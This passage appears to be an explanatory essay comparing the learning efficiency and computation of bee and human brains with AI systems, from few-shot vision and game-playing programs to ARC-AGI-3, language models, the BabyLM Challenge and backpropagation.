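A bee's brain has about a million neurons, so its total computation is close to that of some ordinary networks, and comparing them requires less guessing about scaling factors. Cotra had claimed that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by an Open Philanthropy intern, guicost, tested this claim on few-shot classification, learning to recognise a category from a handful of examples.

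The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Bees flew into a maze past a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. In training, the rewarded picture was identical to the sample. In the key test, the rewarded picture only belonged to the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better when matching identical pictures. According to guicost, this was because the pictures looked so small from where the bees chose, equivalent to about 20 by 20 pixels.

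To keep the machine's accuracy close to the bees', guicost chose the least accurate of the published networks on a similar task. That network was right 72.8% of the time when sorting 32-by-32-pixel images into five categories, given one example of each. By guicost's conversion, the bees would have scored about 55% with five options.

The network uses about 2e7 FLOP per picture. For the bee, guicost applied Carlsmith's values for human neurons and synapses to a bee's million neurons and billion synapses, and got 1.3e10 FLOP/s. About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which guicost took to be mostly responsible for visual processing and learning, so the relevant share is about 4e9 FLOP/s. At five seconds per decision, the bee uses 2e10 FLOP, or 1,000 times as many as the network.

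That factor of 1,000 depends heavily on two assumptions. The experimenters didn't report how long each decision took, and guicost chose five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". If bees recognised pictures in a tenth of a second, as people can, the ratio would fall to 20. Crediting only 1% of the mushroom bodies' capacity to the task, in line with Carlsmith's middle case for people, would reduce the original ratio to 10. With both changes, the bee would be five times as efficient as the network.

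The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the comparison was unfair to the bees, because the machine's designers had built it for this one task while evolution shaped bees for many. A bee might also recognise the right picture but want to fly somewhere else. He guessed that the result should change by a factor of about 50, which would mean a transformative model needs a twentieth of the brain's computation instead of a thousandth. guicost agreed that the comparison was unfair and advised readers to change their forecasts much less than the raw figure implied. The comparison still came out in the machine's favour, whereas Cotra's adjustment for human designs assumes a gap in the other direction.

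The bees did best at learning. They had been trained only to find exact matches, but they managed to sort pictures by category without further training. In other experiments, bees have learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's and to distinguish human faces. The network needed training on orders of magnitude more few-shot tasks than the bees did before it could learn a new category from one example. However, each bee had about 80 rewarded visits over three days before testing began, and evolution may have supplied some of the knowledge it needed.

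Bees also gather information by moving, which a classifier working from one still picture can't do. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain that recognises patterns with very few neurons, because flight movements give the brain clearer signals. Without this active scanning, the model chose correctly only 60% of the time, according to Yale Scientific. Some of a bee's efficiency may come from how it moves, and a machine that could move its camera might need fewer operations than a still-image classifier.

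## Game-playing systems and human learners

Games let researchers compare learning as well as performance, because developers often publish how much a program practised, and a human player's practice is easy to estimate. The machine's disadvantage depends on whether it is measured in operations or experience.

### StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the game's top league in 2019. Cotra estimates that its training took about 1e23 FLOP and 400,000 subjective years of play, and notes that human professionals generally train for a few years. A professional who practised ten hours a day for five years would play for 18,250 hours, or 6.6e7 seconds. In that time, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform 6.6e22 operations.

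AlphaStar therefore used about 1.5 times as many operations as the professional, a negligible difference given that the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. But it played for 400,000 years, or 3.5 billion hours, about 190,000 times as long as the professional needed. It could play that much more with a similar number of operations because its network is tiny. Dividing 1e23 FLOP by 1.3e13 seconds of play gives about 8e9 FLOP per second, including the work of adjusting the network, and the brain estimate is about 125,000 times higher.

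Including the professional's childhood adds 18 years at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 5.7e23 operations, for a total of 6.3e23. By this count, AlphaStar used a sixth as much compute as the person. The gap in experience shrinks too, from a factor of 190,000 to about 20,000, because the person now has 20 years of experience instead of two. But counting the whole childhood as StarCraft training is unfair, because the player also learned to walk, talk and read in those years, and the same childhood would have prepared them for almost any other occupation. AlphaStar had a head start as well, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded human games. Neither total includes what evolution contributed to the player.

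AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes of practice would imply a lifetime multiplier of 100,000, even though its training took only a tenth of one lifetime's computation. That multiplier combines the experience a small network needs with the computation a large network uses to run. This would be right if larger networks needed at least as much experience as small ones, as Cotra's formula assumes. If a larger network could learn StarCraft from less play, 100,000 would be much too high.

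### Dota, Go and Atari

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the system's training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7e22 FLOP. This is nearly equal to the 6.6e22 FLOP estimated for the brain of a professional player over five years of practice.

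Cotra's figure of 7,000 years of experience for OpenAI Five is too low. When OpenAI announced the system's victory over the world champions in April 2019, it reported about 45,000 years. Details in OpenAI's paper support a total of roughly that size. The system learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds for 180 days, or 1.6e13 frames in all. At 7.5 frames per second of play, that would be about 65,000 years, or somewhat less if the system reused frames or often worked with smaller batches. By OpenAI's total, the system played about 22,000 times as much as the professional, compared with 3,400 times by Cotra's.

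OpenAI Five had a simpler task than its human opponents. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy. It also read about 16,000 values directly from the game, because producing and processing images would have multiplied the computation needed. A human player's 1e15 FLOP/s includes processing what's on the screen. But copies of the network controlled all five heroes on its team, so one could fairly compare it with five professionals, who together would have used 3.3e23 FLOP.

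The program beat the champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games. Cotra thought its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy, so it could be trained on feedback over about two minutes even though games lasted much longer. If so, some of its success came from a skill that requires little planning ahead.

In Go, a program can substitute computation for experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from 29 million games against itself in its longest run, which took roughly 2e23 FLOP by OpenAI's later estimate. A person who plays one-hour games ten hours a day for ten years plays 36,500 games and uses 1.3e23 operations. The machine needed about 800 times as many games, a much smaller gap than in StarCraft or Dota. One reason is that it ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which it could do because the rules of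 Go fully determine the result of any move. The simulations required more computation but no additional games.

EfficientZero, introduced by Weirui Ye and colleagues in 2021, does something similar for Atari games without being given the rules. It learns to predict how a game will respond, uses those predictions to search ahead, and trains on the same recorded play many times. After about two hours on each of 26 games, its median score was slightly above that of a human tester who had also practised for about two hours. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, had trained on about 38 days of play per game, roughly 500 times as much. EfficientZero trained for about seven hours on four graphics processors. If each was as fast as a V100, that is at most 1e19 FLOP per game, compared with 7e18 for the tester's brain during two hours of practice.

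| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Human practice used for comparison | Operations, machine ÷ human | Experience, machine ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 1e23 | 18,250 hours | 1.5 | 190,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7e22 | 18,250 hours | 1 | 22,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2e23 | 36,500 games | 1.5 | 800 |
| EfficientZero, per game | At most 1e19 | 2 hours | At most 1.4 | 1 |

The close agreement on operations is partly luck. A different guess about the professionals' hours would change the operations ratios by a factor of two or three, and a different brain estimate could change them by a factor of 100. But the ratios for experience vary by more than five orders of magnitude, while those for operations hardly vary. There is no single number for how much more practice a machine needs than a person, because developers can reduce the amount by using more computation on each moment of play.

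In 2020 Cotra wrote that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had gone decades without dramatic improvement in how much data it needs. EfficientZero still uses SGD, and its gains came from surrounding procedures that extract more training from the same play. These gains don't make EfficientZero a general learner. It learns each game from scratch, while the human tester already knows what a ball, a ladder or an enemy is.

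### The cost of learning to learn

Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that did so. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which a slow method such as SGD trains a network on a great many learning problems until the network can pick up new skills by itself. GPT-3 could already pick up some tasks from a few examples in its input, but Cotra thought a person would understand most of them from the description and finish them in under a minute.

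Her $200 million estimate for a model that learns new video games as fast as a person was a test case for this approach. She assumed that it takes an hour of play to tell whether one version of the model learns better than another. She also guessed that the model must be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and settled on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Her formula for training compute then gives:

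3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

The formula printed in her report uses 1e11 parameters instead of 3e9, apparently by mistake. With 1e11, training would take 4e26 FLOP and, at her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, cost about $4 billion instead of $200 million. With 3e9, the formula implies 65 billion hour-long practice games, or more than 7 million years of play, about 18 times AlphaStar's total.

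Developers have since passed that level of computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train, and that several later models took more than ten times as much. If computation were all that mattered, models should have been learning new games as fast as humans for some years.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark to test almost exactly this ability. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, the foundation said it hoped the new test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, a collection of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers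 avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

To set the human standard, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every person can. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how few actions they took, and used the one in the middle, or just above it, as the baseline. A program's score for a level is:

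Level score = (human actions ÷ program's actions)²

A program that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The score can't exceed 115%, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. When first published, the test gave no bonus for beating the person, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

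Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose a program matches the person on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It earns all 6 points for the first three levels and a quarter of the 4 points for the fourth, for a score of 7 out of 15, or 47%. The foundation averages these scores over all games in the test.

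To limit costs, testers stop a program when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%. A low total therefore mostly reflects levels the program never finished. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It would have got the same score by matching people on the introductory level of one of every thirteen games and failing everything else.

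The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a program can reason between moves for as long as it likes, at any cost, without penalty. The benchmark therefore tests data efficiency but not Cotra's multiplier on running compute. The rule also suits a machine better than it suits the human testers. They were paid $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, with nothing extra for using fewer actions. They had little reason to think a move through, since trying it was often quicker.

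### Results in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's context window.

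OpenAI had drawn attention to this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they are open to all users and nobody developed them for the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely made comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% uses figures from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from Sol's 7.8%.

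Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the fuller harness, well above its best result on the standard one. Earlier models may have appeared to learn slowly partly because they were forgetting.

With the fuller harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did so in the way Cotra expected a meta-learned model would. Astra kept notes on the rules it had worked out, the positions of objects and its planned moves, in a compressed notation it devised as it played. ARC Prize had expected even a program that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person. It now reports that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they grasp how a game works.

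This partly vindicates Cotra's estimate of 2e25 FLOP, but the test is loose. Her figure was for a model trained on billions of hours of games, whereas developers used much of their compute on text and code, so the models above 2e25 FLOP that failed in March 2026 don't refute it. Astra's success doesn't confirm it either, since Astra's training compute may have been far higher. The games are also easier than the ones she had in mind, which take a person several hours to learn. People finish most of these in a few minutes. If the relevant period is ten minutes instead of an hour, her formula gives about 4e24 FLOP, which makes the failures of early 2026 more surprising.

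It is also hard to know how new the games were to Astra. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained earlier models on many puzzles resembling its first two benchmarks. One Gemini model used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. That protects against memorised solutions, but practice on many similar games could still help a model, just as playing video games in childhood helps a person.

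### What a new game costs in computation

Astra used far more computation than people to gain its advantage in actions. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 per game. At Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, $340 would buy 3.4e19 FLOP. Human testers spent about ten minutes on each game, which is 6e17 operations on the central brain estimate, so Astra used roughly 60 times as many. This ratio is crude because computation has become cheaper since 2020, which would raise it, and OpenAI's prices cover more than computation, which would lower it.

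ARC Prize makes a different comparison. It estimates that the electricity a brain would use on one game would cost 0.067 cents, about 500,000 times less than Astra's $340. That ratio is weak evidence of relative efficiency, because the brain's figure covers only energy, while Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit.

A newer result comes from a competition that limits each entry to nine hours on one graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, with no internet connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that Sarbloh, a system that uses a freely available language model, scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. The winner of the competition's first milestone had scored 1.21%.

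Banwait attributes most of the improvement to perception. Sarbloh's hand-written code turns each grid into a list of objects and their spatial relations before the language model sees it. In one informal trial, a Gemini model given the grid as raw numbers used 200 to 300 actions on an introductory level without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and in 6 when it could also use a description of the scene and write programs. A person takes about 10. The foundation, by contrast, had concluded that the input format wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game when researchers supplied a hand-built strategy. Neither piece of evidence is strong, since Banwait ran each condition once and the foundation's result didn't carry over to another game. If Banwait is right, some of the apparent gap in learning comes from how the models perceive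 the grid.

The competition's time limit happens to allow machines about as much computation as a person uses. The chip's peak rate with 8-bit numbers is roughly 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as the central estimate for the brain, and a person playing 55 games at ten minutes each would also need about nine hours. Within that limit, Sarbloh scores 16.53% with the help of code written specially for these games, while a player who matched the human baseline throughout would score 100%. Sarbloh probably used much less computation than the chip's peak rate would allow, because a model running only a few games at a time leaves much of the chip idle. Astra scores almost 100% with perhaps 60 times as much computation as a person uses. Cotra's multiplier of 10 lies between these two amounts, but she set it for the methods of 2020.

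## Language models and the human brain

Language models cover much more of what people use their brains for than game-playing programs do. They write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A current model performs far fewer operations than a brain when it runs. But training the largest ones took as much computation as a brain does in hundreds of lifetimes, and they learn from thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

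### Running cost

The compute needed to run a model is easiest to work out when its developer publishes how many parameters it uses. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released for download in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026). It is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token. Each step uses four of the model's 128 experts, plus one that always runs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

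Cotra estimates that a simple network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter at each step. A model with 52 billion parameters therefore uses about 1e11 FLOP per token. Someone reading four words per second takes in about five tokens per second, so the model uses about 5e11 FLOP per subjective second. The central estimate for the brain is 1,900 times higher.

| Assumption | FLOP per subjective second | Brain estimate ÷ model |
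|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 5 tokens per second | 5.2e11 | 1,900 |
| The same model at 3 tokens per second, Cotra's conversion for GPT-3 | 3.1e11 | 3,200 |
| A model with ten times as many active parameters | 5.2e12 | 190 |
| A model that uses all 1.05 trillion parameters for every token | 1.05e13 | 95 |
| Cotra's central requirement for a transformative model | 1e16 | 0.1 |

The row with ten times as many active parameters allows for stronger models of undisclosed size. Gerke reports in *Large 4*, an article for the technology site Hardwareluxx, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of Mistral's at software development. All the figures for models leave out the computation used to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text.

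Uncertainty about the brain's computation affects the comparison more than any of these adjustments. The brain would use 19 times as many operations as Mistral Large 4 at the low end of Carlsmith's range (1e13 FLOP/s) and 190,000 times as many at the high end (1e17 FLOP/s).

Mistral Large 4 uses between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, a range Cotra thought quite unlikely to be enough for a transformative model. It isn't transformative, so it doesn't prove her wrong, but it does much more than she could have expected from a 2020 model using similar compute. GPT-3 used about 3.5e11 FLOP per token, over three times as much as Mistral Large 4.

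### Long reasoning

Reading speed is a poor guide to how much computation a model uses on a difficult problem, because many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never sees. An hour of brain activity at 1e15 FLOP/s is 3.6e18 operations, enough for Mistral Large 4 to process about 35 million tokens. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, generating that many would cost about $73.

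The model's context window holds at most a million tokens. Filling it takes about 1e17 FLOP, which the brain performs in less than two minutes. A model working on a long task may fill its window many times, or receive the same history again at every step. However, counting every billed token would overstate the computation, because the operator can store and reuse the results of earlier processing. Mistral charges a tenth of its usual input price for text stored this way.

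Clock time provides a simple check when nobody has published the token count. One copy of Mistral Large 4 would have to process nearly 10,000 tokens per second to match the brain's rate of operations. If it runs slower than that and finishes a job at least as quickly as a person would, it has used fewer operations than the person's brain.

Gerke reports a test in which, by Mistral's own account, its model solved 18 of 19 computer-security challenges within 40 minutes. A brain performs 2.4e18 operations in that time, as many as the model needs to process 23 million tokens. This suggests that the model used less computation than a brain would have in 40 minutes, unless Mistral ran many copies at once. The test doesn't establish how long a human expert would have taken.

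The advantage can disappear when a model works longer or explores many possibilities in parallel. GPT-6 Astra probably used about 60 times as many operations as a person on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, judging by the price of the run.

As with vision, only part of the brain works on any one task. If only 5% of its operations contributed to writing a report, the model's advantage would fall from a factor of 1,900 to about 95. Using a model with ten times as many active parameters would reduce it to about 10, and if that model processed ten tokens for every one a person would read or write, the advantage would disappear. None of these assumptions is extreme. The case that language models use fewer operations than brains is therefore strong for short answers but much weaker for hard problems.

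### Training compute

Training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, a third of a human lifetime's computation, even though the model processed 100 lifetimes of reading. That reading amounts to 100 billion subjective seconds, so training used about 3e12 FLOP per second of experience, some 300 times less than the estimate for the brain. As with AlphaStar, the network was small, and its low computation per second offset the extra experience.

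Developers have since increased both the size of their models and the amount of training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, among the largest published estimates for any model.

| Training run or forecast | FLOP | Human lifetimes of computation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 500 |
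| Cotra's lifetime anchor, before her market correction | 1e27 | 1,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after the correction | 1e28 | 10,000 |
| Cotra's short-horizon neural network anchor | 1e31 | 10,000,000 |

The forecasts estimate how much computation a transformative model would have needed with the methods of 2020. Newer models use better methods, so their raw totals understate how close they are to the forecasts. Even so, Grok 4's total is within a factor of two of the original lifetime median. Developers have already used hundreds of lifetimes of computation with these better methods, so it would now be hard to argue that a transformative model needs only a few lifetimes with methods like those of 2020.

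A lifetime's worth of human brain computation has also become easy to buy. Gerke writes that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell processors. If each is as fast as a B200 and runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate, they would perform 1e24 FLOP, or one lifetime's worth, in about three and a half days. In three months, they would perform about 27 lifetimes' worth.

The number of lifetimes isn't a direct measure of inefficiency, because one model learns what many different people know. Mistral Large 4 is supposed to handle more than 160 languages, and a human workforce that spoke all of them would require educating many people. If a model could replace 500 specialists with different skills, 500 lifetimes would be a reasonable amount of training. But each specialist's lifetime also includes much besides the specialty, as the StarCraft professional's did in childhood.

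### How many words a learner needs

Language models train on far more words than children hear. Children learn a language from at most about 100 million words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is over 2,000 times as many. Current training sets contain trillions of tokens, and one with 10 trillion would hold about 75,000 times as many words as a child hears.

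Cotra got a ratio of only 100 for GPT-3 because she compared it with a person who reads during every second of life. At three tokens a second, such a person would read 3 billion tokens by age 32. A real child who hears 100 million words in ten years hears only one every three seconds, including time asleep. Children also see, touch and move things, so a count of words leaves out most of their experience. Cotra's count of seconds includes that experience, but she gives a second of looking out of a window the same weight as a second of reading.

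Cotra's formula for data needs has been reasonably accurate so far. For a network with Mistral Large 4's total number of parameters, it gives about 7 trillion training examples, which is in the same range as today's training sets if each token counts as one example. For only the active parameters, it gives about 600 billion. Developers have made models much better since 2020, but they still train them on far more than the 100 million words a child learns from.

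A child learns language from far less data than GPT-3, but not with far less computation. By age ten, a child's brain has performed about 3e23 operations, almost the same number as GPT-3's entire training. The child had around 100 million words to learn from, or about 3e15 operations per word, compared with a little over 1e12 for GPT-3. Most of the child's operations had nothing to do with language. Still, the child could apply far more computation to each word, which may explain some of the difference in data efficiency.

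### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers have directly tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced one such test, a contest named the BabyLM Challenge. In two of its three tracks, entrants had to train on a supplied collection of either 10 million or 100 million words. In the third, they could choose their own text and add other kinds of data, such as images.

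The contest has two purposes, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Engineers want training methods that need less data, which could also reduce the cost of larger models. Scientists want a model that can learn grammar from a limited amount of text as well as a person does. Analyzing such a model might show which features of human learning make children so efficient.

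The rules now allow entrants to replace the supplied text as long as they keep to the limit. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the 100-million-word collection contains about 28 million words of speech addressed to children, 25 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopaedia in simple English. Most of the rest is conversation between adults. The collection matches the amount of language a child hears much better than the content, because it includes material that toddlers don't encounter, such as encyclopaedia articles.

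In much of the testing, the organisers give a model two pieces of text and check which one it assigns the higher probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. For example, a model that has learned English verb endings should assign a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks". *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) explains that the 2024 contest also tested pragmatics (how people use context to convey meaning) and question answering, including questions about pictures.

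The first contest attracted more than 30 entries. The organisers found that the best beat leading large language models on tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation, even though those models had trained on thousands of times as much text. This is strong evidence that learning the grammar of a language doesn't require trillions of words. The entries weren't necessarily better models overall, because a small network trained on 100 million words can learn how English sentences work but not chemistry or French history, which its training text barely mentions.

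The successful entries didn't learn much like children, either. New training techniques and repeated passes over the same text helped most. Several researchers tried ordering the material from easier to harder, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry that reordered sentences by difficulty. The organisers found that this approach worked less well. But a participant in the 2024 contest writes in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some ideas from human language learning do help, and that recombining the training text in new ways can partly make up for having less of it.

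There is little evidence so far that adding pictures and conversation, which children learn from, closes the gap. Gul and colleagues report that no entry in the track for images and text beat the organisers' own baseline models. Another track let models learn from a teacher model's replies or corrections, but none of its entries beat the best models trained in the ordinary way. Both tracks attracted few entries, and a captioned photograph provides much less than a child gets from handling a cup while someone names it. So the contest hasn't ruled out a large contribution from a child's other senses.

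A more serious limitation is in learning new tasks from examples in the input, which GPT-3 could do to some extent. Gul and colleagues say this ability has been hard to produce in models of BabyLM's size, and they still invite entrants to work on it. A model trained on as much language as a person encounters can therefore do well on grammar and still lack the quick learning that makes people so adaptable.

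### More computation on the same words

Many of the best results in 2024 came from using more computation. The organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, and some were trained on the same text hundreds of times. This agrees with EfficientZero's results on Atari games.

Since 2025, the organisers have limited models on the leaderboard to processing a billion words, including repeats, or 100 million in the smaller track. That usually means ten passes over the text. They consider hundreds of passes unrealistic as a model of childhood, although they accept that children may learn from remembering what they have heard. They also wanted to keep the contest open to groups without much money. But the rule excludes the entries most relevant to how little data a machine needs when computation is plentiful.

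There is no limit on computation. Gul and colleagues think one would be hard to enforce, and they doubt that entries use more computation than a child's brain does. They are almost certainly right about the second point. GPT-2 Small, one of their baselines, has about 124 million parameters. Training it on a billion words takes about 1e18 FLOP, which a brain performs in about 17 minutes on the central estimate. Even 300 passes over the 100 million words would take only as much computation as a brain performs in about eight hours.

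An entrant with the 3e23 FLOP that a child's brain performs by age ten could train a network of about 40 trillion parameters within the billion-word limit. That is closer in size to the brain, with its 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, than to any BabyLM entry. Such a network could easily memorise its text instead of learning general rules from it, so its designers would need good ways to prevent that. Until someone tries something on that scale, BabyLM can't show whether the data gap exists because people have a better learning method than machines or because they apply a much larger network to the same few words.

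Cotra's forecast assumes that the second explanation can't be complete, because in her formula a larger network needs more examples. That assumption was reasonable for networks trained on plentiful data, where each example appears only once or a few times. The BabyLM results suggest that developers usually use so much data partly by choice, though they don't overturn her assumption. When new text is easy to get, it makes sense to train a smaller network on more of it, so nobody finds out how little text a larger network would have needed.

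### What the models still can't do

It is hard to say when a language model and a person are equally able. The model may know far more languages, laws and programming libraries than any person, yet fail at something a new employee would learn in a week. According to Mistral figures reported by Gerke, Mistral Large 4 completed 59.9% of the tasks on Automationbench, which requires a model to carry out several steps largely on its own, while the company's previous model completed 6.3%. Without a human score on the same test, we can't judge from these figures how close the model is to a person, but they suggest that such abilities can improve quickly without the model's compute approaching the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s.

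One could conclude that artificial networks already need less computation than brains for much skilled work. Cotra expected something like this in 2020. She thought models trained on tasks with quick feedback could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and looking up research papers. Her examples included a Microsoft system with 0.37 billion parameters that completed lines of code, and she thought such tools were already "a little bit useful". That system used less than 1e9 FLOP per token. Mistral Large 4 uses about 140 times as many and can do a much wider range of tasks.

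A sceptic could answer that developers have automated only the parts of thinking that need little computation. Brains do much besides producing text, and the remaining abilities may need most of the brain's capacity. One example is learning a complicated job over several months, with little feedback and without forgetting the early lessons. If so, the small amount of computation that today's models use is about as weak a guide to what those abilities would require as the small amount a pocket calculator uses.

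Cotra described a version of this disagreement when she considered how to average the horizons of many different skills. Some people expect that a model will learn useful concepts by predicting text or other data, and can then apply them to longer tasks after very little extra training. Others think that perhaps 1% or 10% of the training must be practice at the long tasks themselves. If 1% of the examples each took a subjective year, the average horizon would be at least three and a half days, about 10,000 times the 32 seconds Cotra used for her short-horizon anchor. This would raise the training requirement by the same factor.

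Cotra also tried a compromise in which most examples involve short skills and progressively fewer involve longer ones. At each stage, a fixed share of the remaining examples goes to the shortest skills left. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 subjective minutes, but with a share of 20% it is 4.4 years. The training compute required therefore changes by a factor of about 150,000, even though the network and the list of skills stay the same. Cotra said she at first leaned towards thinking that long tasks would dominate, but became very uncertain after discussing it with others.

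The success of language models supports the more optimistic side of this argument, at least for work that people can check quickly. Text prediction was useful preparation for programming, translation and many other jobs. This success is weaker evidence about skills that take months to learn, because a person usually spends months learning a job only once, while the model has been trained on thousands of written accounts of other people doing it.

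The sceptic's argument is also more applicable to training a model than to running it. Even if a model needs years of simulated experience to learn how to manage a project, the finished network might be no larger than one that translates novels. Evidence that a missing skill takes a lot of compute to learn would support a higher estimate for training, but not Cotra's estimate of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for running the model. Defending that estimate would require showing that the missing skills need a much larger network. This is possible, since the brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Mistral Large 4 has parameters, but the brain could also be using the extra synapses to learn from less data, or to do things that a transformative model could leave out.

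## Backpropagation and the brain's learning rules

A brain may learn from less data than an artificial network because it has far more connections, or because it has a better rule for changing them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, described the basic problem of learning as deciding whether to strengthen or weaken each connection (WBUR, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, 2025). Researchers call this credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to working out which moves did most to win or lose a game of chess.

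### Backpropagation on three weights

Almost all modern networks solve the problem with backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. In a minimal network for this, one connection runs from the sight of the river to a hidden unit, and two more run from the hidden unit to the expected sound and the expected smell. Each connection multiplies the signal by its strength, called a weight. If the input and all three weights are 1, the bear expects a sound of 1 and a smell of 1.

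One day the bear smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The sound should have been 0, so its error is 1, while the smell has no error. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is 0.5. Backpropagation calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, which is that weight's gradient:

Sound weight: sound error × hidden activity = 1 × 1 = 1

Smell weight: smell error × hidden activity = 0 × 1 = 0

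First weight: (sound error × sound weight + smell error × smell weight) × input = (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) × 1 = 1

Backpropagation is named for the last line, which passes the errors backwards through the later weights to reach the earlier one. The network then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.2, the first weight and the sound weight fall to 0.8 and the smell weight stays at 1. The next time the bear sees the river, it expects a sound of 0.64 and a smell of 0.8. The loss has fallen to about 0.22, but the expected smell, which was right before, is now wrong.

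In a network with a billion weights, one backward pass computes the gradient for every weight. It takes roughly twice as many operations as running the network forwards, however many weights there are.

### Learning from random changes

A simpler learner could change its weights at random and keep the changes that helped. Suppose the bear's network raises its first weight by 0.01 and lowers its sound weight by 0.01. The two effects on the sound cancel, so the loss hardly changes and the network learns nothing, even though both weights should decrease.

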